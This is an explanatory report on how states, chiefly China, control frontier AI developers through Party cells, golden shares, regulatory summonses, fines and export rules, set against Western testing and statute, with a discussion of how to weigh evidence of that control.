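# How states control frontier AI developers in China and the West

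## What it means for a state to control an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the best available at the time. Nearly all of them are in the United States or China. Governments have various ways to influence what these companies build, release and sell abroad, and what output they allow from their products. China's methods include Communist Party organisations inside firms, small state shareholdings with special rights, informal summonses, approval of chatbots before public release, limits on staff travel, and export rules. The United States and Britain have relied mainly on voluntary testing, and the European Union on statute. Since June 2026, the US government has also used export-control orders against models already on the market.

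Legal power to interfere is only part of control. A state controls a developer to the extent that the company's actions depend on what the state wants. Nobody can directly observe what a company would have done if the state had wanted something else, which is why informed people can disagree about how much Beijing controls the same Chinese company.

### The companies and their overseers

Five of China's leading AI developers are young, independent companies: DeepSeek in Hangzhou, which Liang Wenfeng started out of his hedge fund; Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in Beijing; and MiniMax and StepFun in Shanghai. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by the data vendor WireScreen, covers the share registers of all five. Each is owned by a different mix of founders, technology platforms and state funds. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, while the other three were still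 private in August.

Alibaba and ByteDance are older and much larger. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and its chatbot Doubao has passed 200 million daily users, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao's general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). The difference in size probably matters for control, because a regulator can threaten any of the licences a platform needs for news and video, while a laboratory that mostly trains models has fewer permissions to lose. Osawa reports in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have also started training their own models.

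The main Western developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, which makes Gemini.

No single agency oversees AI in China. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of regulatory systems, describes the internet regulator as responsible for data, algorithms and security, the planning agency for long-term plans, and the science ministry for research funding. The table adds the other bodies that matter most to developers.

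| Body | Its hold over developers |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Registers AI services before they open to the public; polices content and data |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; reviews foreign investment on security grounds |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), China | Keeps the catalogue of technologies that need a licence for export or may not leave at all |
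| US Department of Commerce | Administers American export controls |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests advanced models from within the US Commerce Department |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests advanced models for the British government |
| European Commission's AI Office | Enforces the EU's duties on makers of general-purpose models |

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

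One aim is to control what models output. The Jamestown Foundation describes information control as a core design requirement of China's system, and companies see it as a business risk. Before its listing, Zhipu warned investors that the rules oblige it to act as a gatekeeper against illegal information and that it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article from early 2026 carried by The Star.

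A second aim is to keep technology and people in the country. Chinese export rules restrict the transfer of TikTok's underlying algorithm, and ByteDance kept control of it when it gave up majority ownership of TikTok's American business. Limits on researchers' travel have the same aim, since much of a laboratory's knowledge is in the heads of its staff.

States also direct where money and chips go. *China's AI Policies*, a survey of developments up to May 2026, describes how the government directs investment in infrastructure and research and channels funds through state-owned enterprises. Much of this works by rewarding firms. In March 2025 the city of Shenzhen gave more than 40 AI and robotics firms nearly 200 million yuan (about $27 million) in vouchers for computing power, and Shanghai followed with a 6 billion yuan scheme. Nye and Sun (2026) note in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive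 Alignment* that the eligible fields match the central leadership's list of priorities.

The remaining aim is to prevent dangerous models and accidents. Xi Jinping told officials in January 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control". An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since the start of that year, requires risk monitoring and safety assessments for AI, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and an official *anquan* assessment may consist largely of checks for forbidden content. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the New York Times that California's AI law makes companies plan for a system that escapes human control or causes many deaths, whereas Chinese rules concentrate more on information and data protection.

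A tool can serve one of these aims well and do nothing for another. An official who approves the appointment of a company's chief censor has strong control over speech but none over whether the next model can help someone build a weapon. A ban on foreign travel keeps a researcher in the country without making the research safer. A laboratory test for dangerous biological knowledge does not restrict political speech.

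A state's aims also conflict with each other. China's first draft rule for generative AI, in 2023, would have required all training data to reflect "core socialist values". That would have set Chinese developers back by months, because early models learned from an internet full of material that China censors. The final rule, published that July, applied the information controls only to output available to the general public. Officials had the power to keep the stricter requirement but chose growth. When a state doesn't use a tool of control, the reason may therefore be its priorities more than any limit on its power.

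### Questions to put to each tool

Reliability and losses both matter when judging a tool. Reliability is how often using the tool changes what a developer does, including when obeying hurts the developer. Losses cover any money, investment, talent, openness or legal certainty that the tool's use takes from the state, the firm, its staff or the public. Five questions help to estimate both.

- **Has the state used it against a firm's wishes?** A company that signs a pledge to do what it already planned has shown nothing about the pledge.
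- **Did the firm obey when obedience was costly?** Amending a document costs little. Cancelling a share sale or withholding a finished model costs a great deal.
- **How fast did it work?** A fine that arrives a year after a release cannot stop the release.
- **What does it reach?** Some tools touch only the public service. Others reach training, the staff, or the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a company has published its weights, nobody can recall every copy.
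- **Who bears the cost?** A travel ban is cheap for the ministry that imposes it and expensive for the engineer.

Estimating how reliably companies follow a state's instructions requires counting the cases in which they don't comply as well as those in which they do. Few such counts exist. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) provides one. From 2015 the Chinese Communist Party required state-owned companies to write the Party's role into their corporate charters, following a model text. This looked hard to refuse, since the state was a shareholder and only the wording of the charters had to change, yet by 2018 about 10% of the publicly traded companies had not done it. It would be odd to assume that private AI developers would comply more often with more burdensome demands, though they might well do so if the leadership cared more about the demand.

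### When nobody uses the veto

State control is hardest to measure when the state's powers leave no trace of use. ByteDance is a well-documented case. In April 2021 three state groups, one of them a fund connected to the CAC, paid 2 million yuan for 1% of the company's main Chinese unit. This was a golden share, a small stake with special rights. The Financial Times obtained documents setting out the terms, and the NZ Herald republished its report. The state investors nominate one of the unit's three directors. The other two can outvote him on some matters, but the company cannot appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who runs censorship on Douyin and the news app Toutiao, without his approval.

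If the director never rejects a candidate, he may be approving anyone the company proposes, or executives may already be deferring to him by proposing only people they expect him to accept. The number of rejections is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argued that rare punishment is as consistent with full control as with none, because an agency that expects to be punished for defying its overseers will seldom defy them. The US Congress rarely held hearings on its regulatory agencies in the 1970s, and many observers had concluded that the agencies did as they pleased. To test this, the paper compared the political ratings of the senators who oversaw the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, with the cases the agency chose to bring between 1964 and 1976. When the senators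 were more liberal, a larger share of the cases came under a consumer law they favoured. The agency's choice of cases thus changed with its overseers' preferences, even though they rarely intervened in public. A shift in public opinion could have moved both, so the correlation does not prove control, but it is a far better test than counting hearings.

Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* distinguishes having the power to veto from using it. Congress may soften a bill to avoid a veto, so the power can shape laws even when it isn't used. Between 1945 and 1992, presidents vetoed about 2% of enactments, but the rate reached 20% for very important ones when the opposing party controlled Congress. Cameron argues that a veto usually requires a real disagreement and some misjudgement of what the other side will accept. He also notes that the effect of the veto power is hard to measure by comparison,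 because every president has had it. Chinese technology companies are easier to compare, because the state holds golden shares in only some of them and acquired those stakes at different times.

Applied to a company like ByteDance, this work suggests what to look for:

- The official line changes, and the company changes course before any order arrives. The sign is stronger if companies with a state director move sooner than similar companies without one.
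- The director occasionally refuses, mostly over important appointments or soon after a change of policy, when executives are likeliest to guess wrong.
- Internal papers show candidates or products that executives dropped because they expected an objection.
- The company gives up money or capability that it could have kept.

The director's veto probably has no force if the state and the company plainly disagree for years, yet the company gets its way and the director does nothing. Comparing companies also has a weakness, because officials choose to take stakes in firms with a large influence on public opinion, and those firms may have been more cautious to begin with.

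Beijing's attitude to AI changed in 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders gained confidence after DeepSeek released its R1 model, invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and promoted the technology's use across the country. But encouragement is a poor test of state control because companies welcome it. How they respond to tighter restrictions that hurt their profits would be a better test.

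The same difficulty weakens the most direct argument that Chinese AI companies obey in advance. Nye and Sun argue that these companies now arrange their businesses around state priorities before anyone tells them to, and put profit second. Alibaba announced a 380 billion yuan investment in cloud and AI infrastructure days after Xi met technology executives in February 2025. Its cloud revenue growth then rose to 34%, and orders outran its supply of servers, so shareholders with no interest in politics could have wanted the same plan. Zhipu moved its training to Huawei chips after Washington put it on a list that restricts exports of American technology. The move suited Beijing's wish for self-reliance, but the restrictions had also left Zhipu with fewer alternatives. Both cases fit Nye and Sun's thesis but give little reason to prefer it to a commercial explanation.

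A better candidate for state control is US influence over ByteDance, a Chinese company. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, said in 2026 that ByteDance would not use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, even if its models fell behind those of Chinese rivals. Hess (2026), in *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*, links the decision to fear of the US government. If ByteDance keeps to this, it will be accepting a disadvantage to satisfy a foreign government. However, a founder's stated intention is weaker evidence than a record of how the company trained its models.

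Lin and Milhaupt found unprompted compliance on a larger scale. Nearly 6% of listed private companies adopted some of the Party's charter provisions although the policy did not apply to them. The practice was most common where directors or chief executives had political connections, according to *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. These companies appear to have been obeying in advance, or at least advertising their obedience. But adding a clause to a charter takes little effort, and it does not show that the company makes decisions any differently.

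An unused veto may also matter for reasons other than a company's fear of it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) introduces an essay by Angela Xiao Wu, who describes how private platforms conceded some decision-making power to the state in exchange for the streams of news they needed. A lawyer quoted by Caixin Global (2026), discussing the spread of golden shares in cross-border deals, said that the rights attached to them give regulators sensitive information as well as leverage. An official who sits on the board and reads its plans every quarter can raise an objection elsewhere without using the veto.

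### Which evidence deserves most trust

Published orders and rules rank highest as evidence because they have a date, an addressee and exact wording, and anyone can compare a draft with the final text. They establish what the state demanded, but not whether companies complied. Some state-owned firms, for example, ignored the charter policy.

Company filings come next, because a false statement to a securities regulator or stock exchange can bring penalties. Daily Sabah reported that Weibo, a Chinese social media company listed in New York, disclosed in an American filing that a state-linked investor had bought into its main domestic unit in April 2020 and could appoint one of the unit's three directors. Filings are biased, since companies describe risks broadly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. WireScreen also points out that China's public register doesn't cover the foreign holding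 companies above many Chinese businesses, which file nothing in China. Registers also list who owns shares but not how the owners use them.

Academic studies can count failures as well as successes and explain their methods. For AI, they tend to be out of date and to cover the wrong companies. Lin and Milhaupt's data cover only listed firms and end in 2018, before any of the five independent developers existed. Such studies are most useful for judging how a type of tool works in general.

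Press reports from unnamed sources rank last as evidence, but they are sometimes right long before better evidence appears. In August 2021 The Information revealed the ByteDance stake. According to Euronews (2021), the 1% holding came from corporate records, and the right to name a director came from two people with knowledge of the arrangement. The Financial Times later found that right in the company's documents, and a chart of ByteDance's structure, described by Fortune (2023), also showed the state holding. The stake and the board seat are now well established, but this evidence doesn't show how often the director has opposed a decision.

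Outsiders know about China's informal tools mostly from employees, investors and officials who will speak only anonymously. An informal order has no published text, and companies cannot readily challenge it in court, so no judgment describes it. The people who receive it depend on the officials who gave it for licences and permissions, so they rarely talk on the record. When the Financial Times asked about golden shares, Tencent and Kuaishou declined to comment, and Alibaba, Bilibili, Weibo and the CAC did not respond. Private developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also do not have to publish a prospectus.

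Press coverage probably misses much routine obedience, because people have a reason to call a reporter when an order angers a founder or wrecks a deal, but not when everybody quietly follows it. Coverage is even more likely to miss cases where companies obey before anyone asks. It can also overstate the state's part, because an executive may find it convenient to blame Beijing for a commercial decision. A report deserves more weight when a second outlet confirms it through different people, or when it predicts something that outsiders can later check, such as a new name on a share register.

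## Party cells and golden shares in private technology firms, 2012 to 2023

Party cells and golden shares both put someone who answers to the Party or the state inside a private company. Outsiders know more about them than about most of China's informal tools, because company charters often mention cells and the business register lists shareholders. Cells exist in companies of every kind, but golden shares are much rarer, and most known cases are at internet companies that carry news, video or social media.

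### The three-member rule

The Communist Party's constitution requires any organisation, including a private company, that has at least three Party members to form a cell. An organisation with more than 100 Party members forms a Party committee, which may oversee many cells. Since 1993 the Company Law has also required companies to set up Party organisations as the Party constitution prescribes, and to provide "necessary conditions" for their activities. Companies pay for those activities out of their management expenses.

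Neither text gives a cell power over a private company's business. The Party constitution treats state-owned and private companies differently, as Almén and Carlsson (2025) point out in *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses*, a joint study by Sweden's defence research agency and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. In a state-owned company, the Party organisation takes part in decisions on major issues. In a private one, it carries out Party policy, oversees compliance with the law, leads the trade union and promotes the company's "healthy development". The Party constitution also binds only Party members and Party bodies, so a private board that ignores its cell breaks no state law.

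For years few private companies had a Party cell. After the crackdown of 1989, the Party barred private entrepreneurs from joining, which gave them little reason to host Party meetings. The Party lifted the bar in the early 2000s, but in 2003 only about 6% of private firms had a cell. The main push began in May 2012, months before Xi Jinping became Party leader, with an instruction to spread cells through the private economy. Xi endorsed the push in several speeches, and the share of private firms with a cell rose quickly.

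Later documents added pressure but few new duties. In September 2018 the securities regulator issued a governance code for listed companies. CNAS (2019), a publication of the Center for a New American Security, described the code as requiring a Party organisation in every domestically listed firm. According to Almén and Carlsson, the code only repeated what the Company Law already required of private firms, although they think it sent a signal. In September 2020 the Party told its officials to guide private companies towards a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". Ye Qing, vice-chairman of the official federation of private business, then gave a speech, which had no legal force, calling for Party organisations to control personnel decisions and carry out audits.

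### How a cell could change a decision

If an internet company plans a product that the local Party committee would dislike, members of the company's Party cell may well hear of it early, because many of them are managers. The Party's Organisation Department, which handles personnel, reported in 2021 that 64% of Party committee secretaries in private firms also held senior management posts. Firms often pair similar corporate and Party jobs, so the head of human resources may also run the committee's personnel work. Zaagman, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a principle of "one post, double duty", which makes executives responsible for the Party's interests as well as the company's.

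Some company charters require the board to consult the Party committee before making major decisions. Under the Company Law, a charter binds the company's directors and managers, so this clause gives the Party a legal basis that its own constitution can't provide. Without the clause, a Party secretary can still object in a management meeting, but the board doesn't have to ask for the secretary's opinion.

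The cell also reports to the Party committee above it, which answers to the next one up, so news of the product can reach officials who have no formal connection with the company. Zheng, Xie and Yuan, cited by Almén and Carlsson, compare a company's Party organisation to a "nerve ending" of the Party. Higher officials can then press the firm's Party members, who are subject to Party discipline, or raise the matter with a regulator. In *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, Johnson (2023) considers the Party's disciplinary commission the main instrument of control over private business.

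Each of these steps can fail. Colin Hawes, whom Almén and Carlsson also discuss, notes that members of a company's cell depend on the company for their income and so have a reason to put its interests first. A manager who is also Party secretary may spend more effort explaining the company to the Party than explaining the Party to the company. A report to the local committee has little effect if local officials want the company to grow and pay taxes.

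### Clauses in company charters

Lin and Milhaupt provide the best evidence on the second step. They searched the disclosures of 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each company that added a role for the Party to its charter between 2015 and 2018, they recorded which of ten model clauses it had adopted. The table shows the adoption rates for six of these clauses.

| Clause | State-owned firms that amended (901) | Private firms that amended (145) |
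|---|---|---|
| Set up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Pay for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Management consults the committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

Private firms readily adopted the symbolic clauses but mostly avoided those that would have given the Party a say. Only 53, roughly 2% of the listed private companies in the sample, promised that the board would consult the Party committee before making decisions. Even among state-owned firms that amended their charters, a quarter left this promise out.

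Outside shareholders could sometimes obstruct the policy, because a charter amendment needs two thirds of the votes. In January 2017 the state-owned Tianjin Real Estate Development put its amendment to a vote and lost. The agency that supervises state companies then suspended such amendments wherever the state held less than two thirds of the shares. The company tried again in May, and the amendment passed almost unanimously.

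By 2022, almost half of listed private firms had amended their charters to include the Party. About 82% of these firms used a standard sentence from the Company Law, which adds nothing to their existing duties. The remaining 18%, or about 9% of all listed private firms, gave the Party more than the law already required. These additions were most common in finance and property, where companies depend heavily on the state, and rare in commerce.

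Pressure from above only partly explains why party-building clauses spread through the articles of association of non-state firms. *The Micro-Politics of “Party Building into Articles of Association” in Non-State-Owned Enterprises* uses the 2018 governance code to examine who was behind the amendments, and finds that majority shareholders and other groups pursued their own goals alongside local governments. A controlling owner may want the clause to please officials whose help he needs.

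### Why the counts conflict

Published figures for the share of private companies with a Party cell range from 48% to more than 90%. The Organisation Department reported 73.1% for 2017, up from 58.3% in 2013, while the official federation of private business reported 48% for 2018. Almén and Carlsson suggest that one count may include companies without any Party members while the other leaves them out. This difference could be large enough to explain the gap. For example, if 34 of every 100 private companies had no Party members and 48 had a cell, the share would be 48% of all companies but 73% of those with members.

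A survey found Party cells in 92% of China's 500 biggest private firms by 2020. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) gives an average above 90% across sectors and cites expert estimates close to 100% for technology. These high figures are plausible for companies with thousands of employees, since the Party has almost 100 million members and a big employer will nearly always have the three needed to form a cell. They are hard to reconcile with either official count if they are meant to cover every private business.

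von Carnap also reports 1.6 million cells in private companies in 2023. Almén and Carlsson give the same official figure as the number of Party organisations in companies generally. It can't be turned into a share of firms, because one company can have many cells. Alibaba alone had 200 by 2018, with more than 7,000 Party members. The official total also fell from 1.87 million in 2017 to 1.47 million in 2019, although nobody reported companies closing their cells. A change in the method of counting seems likelier than a mass dissolution.

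The disagreement matters little for AI developers, because Alibaba and ByteDance are far above the threshold and a laboratory with a few hundred university graduates probably passes it too. It is much less certain what a cell does.

### What researchers found inside companies

Case studies of four private companies in Guangdong province, published in 2026, found that the role of Party cells varied notably from firm to firm. The researchers visited the companies in September 2023. They interviewed the Party secretary at two of them and senior managers at the other two, toured the premises, and compared what they heard with company documents and central Party policy. They took notes by hand because the subject was too sensitive to record.

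The electronics maker CVTE had the strongest Party organisation. About 1,700 of its 6,000 employees were members, and it had 17 branches, including one in each business unit. The Party secretary was also the company's chief strategic resources officer, and the personnel manager sat on the Party committee. But no committee member sat on the board, the chief executive was not on the committee, and the company's Party members elected the secretary. Much of the committee's work concerned company culture, staff welfare and charity.

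NetEase, one of China's largest internet companies, does work closer to that of an AI developer. It had 1,331 Party members among 30,000 staff, and its Party secretary was one of twelve vice-presidents. A company director told the researchers that the Party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions. Yet during the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022, a team guided by the Party committee checked news content against the Party's line and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. The case studies do not report how many NetEase adopted.

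The chief executive of Lion TCR, a biotechnology firm with about 180 employees and headquarters in Singapore, described its Party organisation's function as symbolic. Haoyuan, a family business that runs a resort, used its cell for study sessions and events. The founder's own connections to provincial politics probably mattered more to the company than the cell did. An outsider who knew only that each of the four companies had a Party organisation would have missed these differences.

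Four companies are a small sample, and Guangdong is one of China's more liberal provinces. A local institute arranged the researchers' access, and managers had reasons to tell foreign scholars that they alone made business decisions. The NetEase example deserves attention because it contradicts the general impression the company's director gave.

Swedish managers in China told Almén and Carlsson much the same about their own companies. The study drew on laws, earlier research and eight interviews, seven of them with people who worked in or closely with Swedish firms. Some interviewees did not know whether their company had a cell. The owner of one small business had agreed to set one up to stay on good terms with the local Party committee, but did not know what it reported and said there were no secrets to report. Another interviewee said everybody had heard of the Party's influence on business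 decisions but nobody had seen it. One, however, knew of two cases, around 2018, of the kind of Party influence over boards or strategy that foreign companies feared.

Statistical research is less reassuring than the interviews. Almén and Carlsson cite studies that found private firms with a Party branch were more likely to sign labour contracts and pay social insurance. Zheng, Xie and Yuan, using data from 2004 to 2015, found that companies with a Party organisation manipulated their accounts less, especially if the chief executive was a member. These patterns are consistent with cells passing on official demands, but they could also arise because larger and better-run companies are more likely to have a cell.

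The strongest claims about Party control face the same difficulty. Johnson argues that China's private firms are no longer private in any meaningful sense, and that Party organisations at Alibaba and ByteDance coincide with behaviour that serves the state. But if nearly every large company has a Party organisation, its presence can't explain why one company is more obedient than another. Johnson also acknowledges that nobody can independently verify the accuracy of many of his sources. His broader argument that the Party can force compliance in ways investors can't see may still be right, and it doesn't depend on Party cells being the means of doing so.

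There is no publicly documented case of a Party cell changing a decision at a frontier AI developer. The known links between the Party and the people who run the industry are weaker than the coverage figures suggest. WireScreen counted seven Party members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a list from February 2025. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. The true number may be higher, since membership can stay private for years. Most people learned that Alibaba's founder Jack Ma was a member only in 2018, from a state newspaper. A company can have a cell without a Party member at the top, because any three employees who are members can form one, but a cell made up entirely of junior engineers has less influence over the company than one whose secretary is a vice-president.

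### From selling state media to supervising private platforms

Golden shares originated in Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to keep a veto in industries it was privatising. China's version began with a similar purpose. In November 2013 the Party's Central Committee adopted a reform programme that included "special management shares", which would let state owners sell their majority stakes in media companies to private investors and keep a small holding with a board seat and a say in decisions. The plan would have reduced the state's role in the economy.

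Regulators soon applied the idea to companies that the state had never owned. In May 2016, *Govt mulls new ways to oversee video websites* (Ding, 2016) reported that the media regulator was recommending that each video site sell between 1% and 10% of its shares to state firms. The report, in the state-run Global Times, relied on the magazine Caixin, which had quoted an unnamed executive. According to the Financial Times article in the NZ Herald, the regulator that year told the state groups buying shares to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

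The internet regulator, the CAC, took up the idea in May 2017 in a rule for online news services. Article 1 lists "content management" among the rule's aims, in DigiChina's translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief from a corporate data vendor, traces the CAC's later stakes to this rule, which ordered online news providers to adopt the special management system. The scheme was originally a way for the state to withdraw from media businesses while keeping some control, but by then it had become a way to enter private businesses at almost no expense.

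In a remark that leaked in 2018, Wang Xiaochuan, who ran the search company Sogou, said that "we're entering an era in which we'll be fused together". Zaagman reports that he expected companies might have to set up a Party committee or let state investors take a stake. Wang later founded Baichuan, a developer of large language models.

### Who holds the shares, and in what

The main buyer was the China Internet Investment Fund, a state fund that the CAC set up. It usually acts through small companies created for the purpose, so the register may not show its name next to the platform's. Sayari traced these companies through Chinese records and found the same people in several of them. Wang Yuan is the supervisor of more than one, and Yang Zhao has held posts in those connected with Weibo, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Sayari considers both men probable CAC officials.

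The table combines Sayari's findings with the Financial Times report and Weibo's disclosure. All the stakes are in Chinese subsidiaries. Sayari gives the size of every stake except Tencent's, and each is 1%.

| Company | Unit that issued the stake | Date | State shareholder | Rights on public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Chuangke Network Technology | April 2020 | Wangtou Tongda, which the fund owns | Appoints one of three directors |
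| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, later Beijing Douyin Information Service | April 2021 | WangTouZhongwen, which the fund owns in part | Nominates one of three directors; detailed rights over content and management |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | A new director joined; the company denies that the broadcaster has a veto |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | January 2023 | Online Investment Suicheng, which the fund owns | A new director joined; other terms unpublished |
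| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | October 2023 | Online Investment Zhicheng, whose officers also serve the fund's other vehicles | None published |

ByteDance is the only one of these companies whose charter has shown outsiders the terms in detail. The state's director, Wu Shugang, previously ran the CAC division that supervises online commentary. He can veto the choice of editor-in-chief, call a board meeting at any time, and either chair a "content safety committee" or appoint its chair. The charter also gives him a say over strategy, investment plans, mergers, profit distribution, and the appointment and pay of the top three executives, according to the NZ Herald.

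Sayari identifies Zhang Fuping as both ByteDance's Party committee secretary and its editor-in-chief, a post to which the state's director can block appointments. If Party cells and golden shares reinforce each other anywhere, they probably do so here, because someone who holds both posts can receive instructions through the Party and carry them out as an executive.

At Alibaba, the stake is in a unit associated with the video service Youku and the browser UCWeb. Two people involved in the matter told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over the content on both. The unit's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. No published source connects the stake with the Qwen models.

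Executives at Tencent and the video site Bilibili tried to influence which part of the state would hold shares in their companies, but there is no sign that they thought they could refuse altogether. In January 2023, Tencent was pressing for a state body from its home city, Shenzhen, to take the shares instead of the Beijing fund, a person close to the company told the Financial Times. The buyer that October was a vehicle with the same officers as those behind the other stakes, so Tencent appears to have lost the argument. Bilibili's executives were similarly pushing for a shareholder from Shanghai.

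### Does 1% give full control?

In *1% ownership stake. 100% veto power. Sayari exposes the CCP’s invisible control*, Power says a 1% stake is enough to veto strategic decisions at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The evidence is much weaker than the headline. Sayari's own longer brief is more careful, saying that golden shares can bring a veto and setting out specific rights only for ByteDance. The documented veto at ByteDance covers only the choice of chief censor. The rights also include a say over investment plans, which is weaker than a power to block them.

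There is no publicly known case of a golden-share director vetoing a decision or otherwise overriding a company's wishes, though an unused veto may still influence the company. A manager who spoke to Almén and Carlsson thought that a single board seat would make no real difference to business decisions. Others in the same study saw golden shares as an obvious sign of growing Party control.

Weibo's experience suggests that a state director does not give the CAC full control, even over content. In December 2021, about twenty months after the fund invested, the CAC summoned Weibo's executives, reprimanded them for failures in content moderation and fined the company again. It would have had less reason to do so if the director had been able to settle such matters internally. Oman Observer's *China’s golden tech grab* uses the case to argue that golden shares don't protect firms from regulation,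 and also cites Full Truck Alliance, a freight platform in which the CAC had an indirect stake. The CAC opened a surprise cybersecurity review of that company in July 2021, two weeks after it listed in New York. Both episodes were part of a wider campaign against platforms in which the CAC relied on summonses and fines.

Weibo's shares fell by almost 10% on the day of the announcement, and Full Truck Alliance's fell sharply. But investors were reacting to a fine and a review, and golden shares may have played no part. There appears to be no formal study of how golden shares affect share prices or company conduct. In the closest research, which concerns larger state holdings, Zhang and Liu studied listed private companies between 2013 and 2020. Their working paper, as summarised by Almén and Carlsson, found that profitability declined significantly once the state owned more than 5%. Zhang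 and Liu attribute part of the decline to new Party organisations and the staff hired to run them. Profitability fell more in companies that previously had no Party branch. A 1% holding in a subsidiary could have a much smaller effect, or none.

The price of the ByteDance stake valued the entire unit at only 200 million yuan, so the stake is hard to see as an ordinary investment. It gave the state a board seat cheaply. The company gave up a trivial amount of equity and may have gained access to media and publishing licences, which von Carnap lists among the possible terms of a golden share.

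It is unclear how far these rights extend to AI. ByteDance's charter explicitly covers news and video on Douyin and Toutiao, but none of the published provisions mentions training or releasing a model. Wu's say over investment plans could cover AI spending that goes through the unit whose board he sits on. ByteDance says the unit neither owns nor has input into its global operations. None of the five independent developers appears in von Carnap's 2025 list of confirmed golden-share cases, although a state fund later obtained a vote in DeepSeek.

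The golden shares caused ByteDance more trouble abroad than in China. In 2022 the company took its name off the Beijing unit, partly to distance its overseas products from Wu, according to two people briefed on the matter. American politicians still raised the issue. In March 2023 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, denied before a congressional committee that the Chinese Communist Party controlled his company, and Representative Dan Crenshaw cited the golden shares in response, The Wire China reported.

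## Summonses and fines in China's campaign against its platforms, 2020 to 2022

Between late 2020 and 2022, Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest share listing, fined Alibaba almost $2.8 billion and ordered app stores to remove the country's main ride-hailing app. They mostly used summonses, investigations and fines, although the CAC's fund also took its golden share in ByteDance's main Chinese unit. The campaign was the first large test of whether the state could make private technology firms accept heavy losses.

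### What happens at a summons

A summons (*yuetan*, also translated as "interview" or "regulatory talks") is a meeting at which officials tell a company what it has done wrong and what they want it to change. In April 2015, the CAC issued ten articles on summoning online news services that seriously break the law, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services*. National and local internet offices can call in a company's head or editor-in-chief on grounds that include removing illegal content too slowly and making money by publishing or deleting news. Officials then put a record of the meeting in the company's annual inspection file. A company that doesn't make the corrections risks heavy fines, the loss of its licence or closure, according to Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet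 Companies* (2015).

Other regulators also summon companies. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law, received explicit authority to do so only in 2022, when most of the campaign was over. Since 2023 it has had a four-step procedure, according to Ng in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. A company first gets a reminder letter, then an interview notice, then notice of an investigation, and finally a penalty decision. Provincial authorities generally handle the first two steps and SAMR handles the last two. After the interview, the company must submit a written correction plan by a deadline. If it only partly corrects the problem, or repeats it, regulators may open a formal investigation.

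A summons has no direct legal effect, so a company has little to challenge in court. Companies can in theory sue over the fines and orders that may follow, but few do. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, a study of how China regulates its platforms, explains that courts rarely restrain Chinese agencies and that companies have a lot to lose by fighting them. She calls the companies "pliant", meaning that they obey orders while lobbying to change them. Before the campaign, however, Alibaba and Tencent refused to give the central bank their customers' loan data, on the grounds that the customers had not consented.

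Officials can also put pressure on individual employees. In September 2025 the CAC summoned ByteDance's news app Toutiao and Alibaba's browser company UCWeb over their content. It announced "strict disciplinary actions against responsible personnel", according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba’s Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025). The CAC's fund already held golden shares in the units connected with both products.

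### Thousands of meetings a year

The CAC publishes totals for itself and its local branches, though not always in the same form.

| Period | Platforms summoned | Warned | Fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to late 2017 | about 2,220 | – | – |
| First half of 2022 | more than 3,400 | – | 283 |
| All of 2022 | 8,608 | 6,767 | 512 |
| First quarter of 2023 | more than 2,200 | – | – |
| 2024 | 11,159 | 4,046 warned or fined | – |
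| 2025 | 5,811 | 1,646 | 521 |

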